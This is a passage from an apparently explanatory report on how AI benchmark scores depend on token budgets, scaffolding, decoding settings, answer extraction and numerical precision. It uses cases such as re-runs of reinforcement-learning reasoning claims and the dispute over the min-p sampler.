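g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as flat if g was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, a flat curve gains less than about 0.3 points between half the cap and the full cap. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all six had levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000.

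Under this rule, very few late successes are enough for a curve to count as rising. A FrontierMath curve has 60 attempts in each condition, each worth 1.7 points, so one late success is enough. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 attempts per curve, it takes two.

A curve may flatten because the agent program stopped the model, not because the model reached its limit. Without feedback, repeated answers ended 92% to 100% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where they ended 66%. Most of these attempts ended before using their full budget. The plateau shows that the models ran out of new answers with this prompt and these tools.

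McFadyen and colleagues could still raise scores by splitting the same total token budget among ten separate attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where they counted scores above the median as successes. Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro rose by only 2.8 points each, because these benchmarks' tasks need longer attempts.

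The HealthBench figure may be inflated by grading errors. The grading model's scores differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on about a third of the submissions checked, on a scale where 1 is full marks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but taking the best of ten favours answers whose grades were too high. The problem is much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

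### First, last or any submission

The cumulative curve gives full credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Most published tests accept a single answer. The table shows how much higher a model scored when any correct submission counted than when only its first submission did.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |
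| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the published figures imply that about 24% of first answers were correct. Counting a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct raises the score to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination, but feedback that an answer is wrong still prompts the model to try another.

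This measure is fair only if a user could recognize the correct answer. A programmer can run tests and keep the version that passes, but someone with a difficult chemistry question usually has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider correctness feedback most realistic where an external check already exists.

They also rescored the no-feedback attempts using only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro and attribute this to models keeping their correct answers. This can be true only of the last submission, since the first scored 12.7 points lower than the best. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

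### Longer tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed token budget restricts long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. This minimum rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

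The budget can therefore change estimates of how quickly AI is improving. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

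Newer models in the main experiment also did better at the highest budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on some benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The larger risk here is that a low cap understates a new model's lead, rather than reversing the ranking as it can for the small open models described earlier.

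### Four measures that can disagree

METR's note describes several ways to summarize a curve of score against spending, which can mean tokens, money or time. Suppose two models produce these invented scores:

| Tokens per task | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44% | 20% |
| 1 million | 50% | 40% |
| 10 million | 52% | 60% |
| 100 million | 52% | 72% |

Four of the measures give the following results:

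| Measure | Model R | Model S | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million tokens | 50% | 40% | R |
| Tokens needed to score 50% | 1 million | About 3.2 million | R |
| Score at the plateau | 52% | No plateau yet, at least 72% | S |
| Gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens | 2 points | 20 points | S |

Models are usually compared by their score at a fixed budget, which works well when the curves are nearly flat. Here the winner depends on the budget, and S leads at 10 million tokens. Comparing the budget each model needs to reach a fixed score suits someone who wants the cheapest adequate model, but this measure is undefined for a model that never reaches the target. Only S would reach a target of 60%.

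The plateau score requires the curve to level off, and S's curve hasn't. The gain from extra tokens can be calculated without a plateau, but it ignores the starting level, so a poor model that improves quickly could rank above a good one that has little left to gain.

Another measure in the note subtracts the cost from the value of the result. If a million tokens cost $1 and each percentage point of score is worth $2 per task, R does best at 1 million tokens, with a net value of 50 × 2 − 1 = $99, and S does best at 10 million, with 60 × 2 − 10 = $110. If a percentage point is worth only 50 cents, the best net values are $24 for R and $20 for S. This measure shows whether R or S is better for a particular user, but it requires someone to put a price on a correct answer first.

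### Noam Brown's case for plotting the whole curve

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued against single benchmark scores in an essay and then in a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. His example is GPT-5.5, which looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's published results. At maximum settings, the older model spent longer reasoning on each question. Brown says the new model is substantially better when both do the same amount of reasoning. If so, the published comparison understated the newer model's advantage. Brown's employer benefits from this correction, so curves plotting each model's score against its amount of reasoning would be better evidence than his description of them.

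People often suggest to Brown that evaluators should let every model run until its score stops rising. He replies that this was practical in 2022, when scores soon leveled off, but that a good agent program can now keep a model improving for weeks on some benchmarks. He recommends either fixing a budget of tokens, money or time, or plotting the score against one of them.

Controlling the budget also guards against inflated scores. Without that control, a developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best response and present the result as a better system. The section on debate and self-correction described the same problem.

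In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, Brown applies his argument to safety testing. AI companies' policies require them to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, before release. Most of these policies don't specify how much to spend on a test, he says, although a model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10. He proposes updating them to account for realistic high-compute use.

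For budgets too large to test, Brown suggests measuring the curve as far as is practical and extrapolating from there, though he acknowledges that researchers have done little work on this. Nie and colleagues tried to predict scores at higher caps and succeeded on some benchmarks but failed on MATH-500, so projections from low budgets may need checking with at least a few runs at high budgets.

### The same model in two ARC-AGI-3 setups

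A curve of score against tokens still depends on the program around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by acting. Its developer, ARC Prize, tests models in two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows long.

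*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

A table of each model's highest available score would therefore put Astra 21 points ahead. The formula from the opening section splits that lead into a method gap of 70.3 − 79 = −8.7 points and a setting effect of 100 − 70.3 = +29.7 points. The method gap is negative because Fable scores higher in the only setup with scores available for both models.

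That doesn't prove Fable is the better model, because the standard setup may suit it more. A fair comparison would give Fable its own adapter too. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a score of 99.95% for its program running the weaker Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Fable might also come close to 100% with a suitable program, and the games would then no longer separate the two models.

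Two settings accounted for much of the effect in an earlier OpenAI model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes how retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores of GPT-5.6. Results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, show that extra spending doesn't explain the difference. These are the scores and total costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

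| Effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At every effort level in the table, the adapter gave a higher score for less money. Higher effort was also cheaper, because the model solved the games in fewer moves and needed fewer calls. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, much as Brown recommends. On such a plot, GPT-6 Astra's three standard scores would fall as cost rose. ARC Prize varied the effort setting, and the cost depended on how many moves the model needed, so this doesn't mean that a larger budget hurts the model.

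The standard setup gives every model the same means of remembering earlier steps, which makes scores easier to compare. The adapter is closer to what a customer can use. ARC Prize publishes both scores for Astra, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

### The case for a fixed budget

Long tests are expensive and slow. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, McFadyen and colleagues allowed six models 30 million tokens for each of ten attempts at 100 tasks, a total limit of 180 billion tokens, although most attempts stopped early. In *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, Palazzolo reports that researchers at the ICML conference said a model that works for hours or days can take that long to test. A small laboratory can't draw curves on this scale for every new model.

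The extra tokens may also improve scores very little. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one added 0.3 points. METR considers a single score sufficient when the curve is this flat, though someone has to test a larger budget at least once to know that it is.

A common limit also makes comparison easier. McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress with matched budgets, within a wide range that all the models share. If all the models solve nearly every task under a high limit, they can't be ranked, and a lower limit can reveal differences between them. METR cites this as a reason AISI used a 2.5-million-token cap in some of its time-horizon estimates.

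Fixed budgets can also match real deadlines (see the section on output caps). Brown himself says that waiting a week for an answer isn't very practical and that people work best when they exchange quick responses with a model.

These reasons justify a fixed budget for choosing a product or comparing models under the same conditions. They don't justify treating the result as the most a model can do, which matters when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. An evaluator with less money could rerun a random sample of the failed tasks with ten times the tokens and report how many the model then solved.

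Readers can compare fixed budgets only if evaluators publish them. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including research papers, company reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many answers a model could submit per attempt.

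## Reported reasoning gains re-run with the same decoding settings

In 2025, many research groups reported improving small models' mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. As evidence, the groups usually compared the trained model with the model it started from. If they ran the starting model with a worse prompt, temperature or token cap, part of the reported gain came from those settings.

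Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found little consistency in how these groups had tested their models on the 2024 AIME. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some groups averaged 64 runs, while others reported a single run. They measured how much such choices affect results, then re-ran the published models themselves.

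### How far each setting moves a score

They measured the effects on nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (R1-Distill below), which was trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Five others were versions of R1-Distill that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The default settings were a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a cap of 32,768 tokens.

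| What changed | Largest reported difference |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | 15 points on AIME 2024 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five tested | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation program, two tested | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The two 2024 AIME exams together contain 30 problems, so each problem is worth 100/30 ≈ 3.3 percentage points. A difference of 15 points is four or five problems.

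Hochlehnert and colleagues say the standard deviation between seeds is 5 to 15 points. But if answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points (the square root of 0.25/30), so the 15 is probably the distance between the best and worst runs. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points.

Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less stable. Higher top-p values generally improved scores without making them less stable. Lower output caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long answers.

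The effect of prompt format depended on the model. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a prompt written for mathematics and their own chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. They lost accuracy without a template. Base models, which haven't had that training, may do better without one.

The difference between evaluation programs could be due to chance. R1-Distill scored 26.6% with both, and another model, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each figure averages three runs, so the gap for S1.1-7B amounts to four correct answers out of 90.

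### Which gains survived

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same type of rented machine with the same software. They averaged scores over ten seeds on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on AMC 2023, a 40-problem set from another American contest. On MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, they used three seeds.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-ran some of the same models and averaged 32 answers to each question. These are the AIME 2024 scores of three models trained from R1-Distill, which itself scored 28.7% in the first re-run:

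| Model | Reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's reported score of 46.7% is 18 points above 28.7%, which is more than five problems. In the first re-run its lead was 1 point, less than a third of a problem. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reported score is 3.7 standard deviations above Open-RS3's average in that re-run. Either some other setting differed, or the reported score was the best of many scores.

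DeepScaleR kept a lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it the only model trained from R1-Distill with robust gains across benchmarks. Two others, FastCuRL and II-Thought, improved modestly.

The case against STILL-3 is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for STILL-3, but it led by 6.0 points on AIME 2024. With standard deviations of 5.5 and 4.8 over ten seeds each, the standard error of that lead is √((5.5² + 4.8²)/10) = 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 10.5. This interval accounts for variation between runs on the same 30 problems, but not for the choice of problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, STILL-3 led by 1.7 points.

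Hochlehnert and colleagues also note that the re-run gains fall within the range of R1-Distill's single runs. This is a good reason to distrust a paper that reports one run, but the single-run range is too strict a test for averages over ten seeds, which vary only about a third as much.

Reinforcement learning had clearer effects on base models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three models trained from it, and the instruction-tuned version that its developer released:

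| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Developer's instruct version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

All three trained models gained at least 12 points on MATH-500. LIMR and Oat-Zero also gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

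The models may also have seen the older problems during training. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it still answered 58% correctly. It answered none of the AIME 2025 problems correctly when they were truncated the same way, but that contrast is weaker than it looks because the model solves only 8.7% of them in full.

Fine-tuning on larger models' reasoning traces produced bigger gains, which also appeared on AIME 2025. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two contests, while the instruction-tuned model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. The fine-tuned models had a stronger model's solutions to learn from, so this is not an equal comparison of training methods.

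Of the 14 reported scores that Tu and colleagues checked, eight fell and six rose in the re-runs. AceReason-Nemotron-14B dropped by only 1.3 points on AIME 2024, from 78.6% to 77.3%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 1.6 points.

### Starting scores that were too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting model scored too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a May 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, compares the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with figures from the model developer or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting scores were well below those figures, and in several, even the trained model scored lower than a properly tested starting model.

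One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore, in a summary also titled *Spurious Rewards*, give the starting score as 49.4%, about 15 points below the 64.3% in the standardised re-run. In another of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem.

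The last column below subtracts the standardised starting score from the reported final score.

| Training | Reported start | Reported end | Standardised start | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% | 6.5 of 21.4 |
| 7B, reward for answer format only | 49.4% | 63.2% | 64.3% | −1.1 of 13.8 |
| 7B, reward for correct answers | 49.4% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 14.2 of 29.1 |
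| 1.5B, one training example | 36.0% | 73.6% | 51.7% | 21.9 of 37.6 |

More than half of the one-example gain remains, as does about half of the gain from correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappears.

These remainders are rough because each combines a final score from one setup with a starting score from another. A better prompt might also have raised the trained model's score, which would make the remaining gain larger. To find out, both models must be run in the same setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues did that for the three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, close to the 14.2 that remain for correct rewards. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons aren't fully fair, because the developer's figures came from prompts with worked examples and some of the papers used none.

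They argue that the training may have taught the model little more than how to cope with the test's format. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) supports this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The official chat template lowered the untrained model's MATH-500 score considerably, and reinforcement learning mostly restored it to the untrained model's score without the template. The comparison was therefore unfair even though the template was the same before and after training, because it held back only the untrained model.

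*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the *Spurious Rewards* researchers, reports a similar effect. It reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards. It also reports that the original findings hold across several prompts.

It is still unclear why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: the training algorithm amplifies behaviors the model already has, the model has memorized the test problems, or the effect depends on how strong the model is. The gains were small or negative for the Llama and OLMo2 models, and largely vanished on AIME 2025.

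### The same answers read by another program

Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their models' individual outputs so that others could rescore them. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored outputs from released models, changing only the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a response.

On one science question, Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with reinforcement learning also chose B, but put its answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command often used to mark a final result. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

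Lyu tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Each pair consisted of an untrained model and its trained successor. The average gain was 22.5 points with answer extractors copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with an extractor that read answers in either form. The other 18.5 points, or 82% of the original gain, came from where the models wrote their answers. That share was 77% when language models, rather than extractors, read a sample of the responses.

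The result depends heavily on the prompt and the extractor. In a pilot that worded the request for a boxed answer differently, the share for one pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the two main prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points with box-only extractors, 9.8 with Lyu's extractor, and only 1.0 with an extractor that also picks up letters elsewhere in the text.

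The effect also nearly disappeared in a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and its successor trained with a different recipe, where the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Even before that training, Qwen2.5-32B used the box when asked. Lyu can't tell whether the difference comes from the model's size, the recipe or the starting model. The 82% doesn't apply directly to published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and paired some extractors with benchmarks their developers don't use them for.

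### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Rounding can change a model's output even with greedy decoding, as Luo and colleagues suspected in their attention comparison. With rounding, even the sum of three numbers can depend on the order of addition.

BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 again leaves it at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same result in both orders.

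Graphics cards split long sums into parts and compute the parts in parallel. The split can depend on the type of card, the number of cards and the batch size (how many requests the software processes together). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the calculation can be fully repeatable while users still see different outputs. A user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same time, so the batch size changes from one run to the next.

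*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. A long reasoning trace has many such near-ties, and a different choice at an early one can change the rest of the trace.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of AIME 2024 accuracy across the setups, in percentage points.

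| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

For the first model, 9.15 points corresponds to nearly three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, its standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, because changes on individual problems largely cancel out.

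The length of its AIME responses also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of that difference comes from the output caps, which were 32,768 tokens for the two reasoning models and 2,048 for the other two. Even so, if a study used one greedy run per question, a change of hardware could look like the effect of a method claimed to shorten reasoning.

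Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend 32-bit precision (FP32) for anyone who can do only one greedy run. Their software stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits.

The 8-point spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues found between computing clusters may not come from rounding alone. They averaged over several seeds, which should remove most random variation, so the clusters may also have differed systematically.

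### Identical settings or recommended ones

The two groups that re-ran the reasoning models disagree about whether a fair comparison requires the same decoding settings for every model. Tu and colleagues want the trained model and its baseline to share one decoding setup, with accuracy plotted against the number of samples. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping those values for every benchmark. They did this in their main comparison, which used the same hardware and software for all models but not the same temperature.

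Using the same decoding settings for every model removes a confound and leaves evaluators less room to favour one model. But a shared setting can suit one model better than another. In an invented example, model P scores 30% at a temperature of 0.6 and 24% at 1.0, while model Q scores 26% and 29%. P leads by 4 points at the lower temperature, and Q leads by 5 at the higher one. If each model runs at its better temperature, P leads by 1 point.

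Recommended or tuned decoding settings show what each model can do when used properly, and Chandak and colleagues list using recommended temperatures as one way to avoid low baselines. But a developer may have chosen its settings to do well on the same benchmark, or one model may get more tuning than the others. Picking the best of several settings can also produce an apparent gain from noise alone. If 11 temperatures are equally good and each ten-seed average has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the 11 averages will overstate the model's true score by about 2.4 points on average.

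The test programs that evaluators use follow neither principle strictly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four programs for GPQA Diamond, with the default temperatures given in the opening section:

| Program | Default temperature | System message | Requested answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 | None | None |
| simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line |
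| gpt-oss | 1.0 | None | The option's letter |
| openbench | 0.5 | Same for all models | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line |

OpenAI's simple-evals uses one default temperature but varies the system message by model. It gives reasoning models no system message and some older Claude models a long one. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models in its own tests.

These differences have had little effect on the scores the largest developers publish for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared developers' figures for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own standardised runs and found that most agreed closely. The largest discrepancies in the re-runs came from small models on 30-question tests.

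The choice matters more with agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, changing the program around the model moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI recommends using a standard program to compare models and each developer's leading product to measure the most that AI can do.

A paper can largely meet both demands by testing its baseline at several values of a decoding setting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that combines an untrained Qwen3-4B with its trained version. The researchers ran the trained version alone at three temperatures on 120 AIME problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. It scored 58.25% at 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. They ran the new method only at 0.6, where it scored 67.50%, 6.1 points above the baseline's best result. They kept top-p at 0.95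 throughout, and another value might narrow the gap.

Providers differ in which sampling settings they accept, so evaluators may be unable to use the same temperature for every model. A setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct effort setting, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Other providers cut responses off below the limit Epoch AI had requested. Evaluators can catch such faults by changing one setting at a time and checking that the length or content of the responses changes.

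## The min-p sampler: when one method gets more tuning than its rivals

An evaluator comparing two models can give both the same decoding settings. This doesn't work for comparing decoding rules, because each rule has its own setting, and 0.1 means something different for top-p than for min-p. The evaluator can still equalise tuning effort by trying the same number of settings for each rule before reporting its best score. A dispute over the min-p sampler shows how much this can matter.

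### How min-p works

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 0.80, the threshold is 0.08. If the model is less certain and its top token is at 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.02 and more alternatives survive.

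In an invented example, token A has a probability of 0.80, token B has 0.10, and twenty unsuitable tokens have 0.005 each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Probability of B | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Probability of each other token | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Top-p at 0.9 keeps | A and B | A, B and 17 others |
| Min-p at 0.1 keeps | A and B | A and B |

At temperature 2, top-p has to include 17 of the 20 unsuitable tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9, and half of its draws come from those 17. The min-p threshold is 0.034, which excludes all 20.

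But top-p at 0.4 would also keep only A and B at temperature 2, so the result depends on which top-p values the tester tries. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly all such rules keep tokens from the top of the same list, sorted by probability, and differ at any one step only in how many they keep. However, no single top-p value will keep the same tokens as min-p at every step.

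The order of operations matters too. If the software drops tokens before applying the temperature, both rules in the example keep only A and B at either temperature.

### The original evidence

The min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reported better quality and diversity than top-p and other samplers, especially at high temperatures. These are its GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

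| Sampler | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | Temp. 1.5 | Temp. 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p's lead at a temperature of 1.5 is far too large to be chance. But someone who wants correct answers would choose a lower temperature, where the lead disappears. With the paper's standard settings, min-p's best score was 40.3%, at a temperature of 0.2, and top-p's was 40.0%, at 0.1. The difference is four questions out of 1,319.

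On GPQA, the larger set that includes GPQA Diamond, min-p scored 26.3% and top-p scored 6.5% at temperature 2. Random guessing would give 25%, so min-p's score shows that it still produced readable answers but is not evidence that the model could still reason.

The tables for two Llama models also list the same min-p scores, to two decimal places, at temperatures 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. One set is probably a copying error.

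### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10, and 54 gave valid responses. The study covered three temperatures and two settings of each sampler. They wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p across all settings. They based this claim on a single test that pooled all the ratings.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-analysed the data and found that the original paper had left out participants' scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. The pooled test also included top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and tends to produce the same story repeatedly. This badly chosen setting scored about 2 for diversity, compared with 6 to 8 for min-p, and pulled down top-p's average.

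Schaeffer and colleagues then looked only at the other settings, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.9. They ran 12 paired tests, one for each combination of temperature, rating and rival sampler. Min-p was significantly better in five tests before correction for multiple testing, and in one after they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 12. Holm's correction also leaves one significant result, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves two.

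This doesn't prove that the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the highest average in all six combinations of temperature and rating, mostly by small margins. But all the participants read the same three stories for each setting, so we can't tell from their agreement whether three other stories would have ranked the same way.

### The best of many noisy scores

The example of 11 equally good temperatures in the previous section showed that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and this error grows with the number of scores. Suppose every configuration has a true score of 50%, but noise makes each measured score either 48% or 52%, equally often. The measured score of one configuration averages 50%. The better of two scores is 52% unless both are low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 51%. The best of four averages 51.75%.

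The min-p paper's creative-writing test, in which a language model compared about 700 pairs of stories per configuration, shows how large this effect can be. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If every configuration had a true win rate of 50% and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest measured rate would average:

| Configurations tried | Expected best win rate |
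|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 52.2% |
| 9 | 52.8% |
| 17 | 53.4% |
| 100 | 54.8% |

The paper lists 17 runs with min-p, nine with top-p and two with plain sampling. Four of the top-p runs used a temperature of 1.5, where top-p nearly always lost, so only five top-p runs had a realistic chance of winning. By this calculation, min-p's extra runs gave it an advantage of about 1.2 points over top-p. The true figure is probably smaller, because all the configurations used the same writing prompts and so shared some of their errors.

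Min-p's best win rate was 56.5% and top-p's was 51.3%, so the number of attempts explains only part of the 5-point lead. But a repeat of min-p's winning configuration with another random seed scored 52.9%, which reduces the lead to 1.6 points. Such a drop is expected if the highest of many scores was partly luck. Top-p's best score may also have been lucky, but the paper lists no repeat of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the choice of scores in the main table. At temperature 1, the min-p paper reported the higher of two min-p scores (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two top-p scores (50.1% rather than 50.4%). These differences are all well within the noise.

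### Equalising the number of configurations

*Show Your Work* (2019) points out that the better method can depend on how much tuning each receives, and it recommends plotting a method's expected best score against the number of configurations tried.

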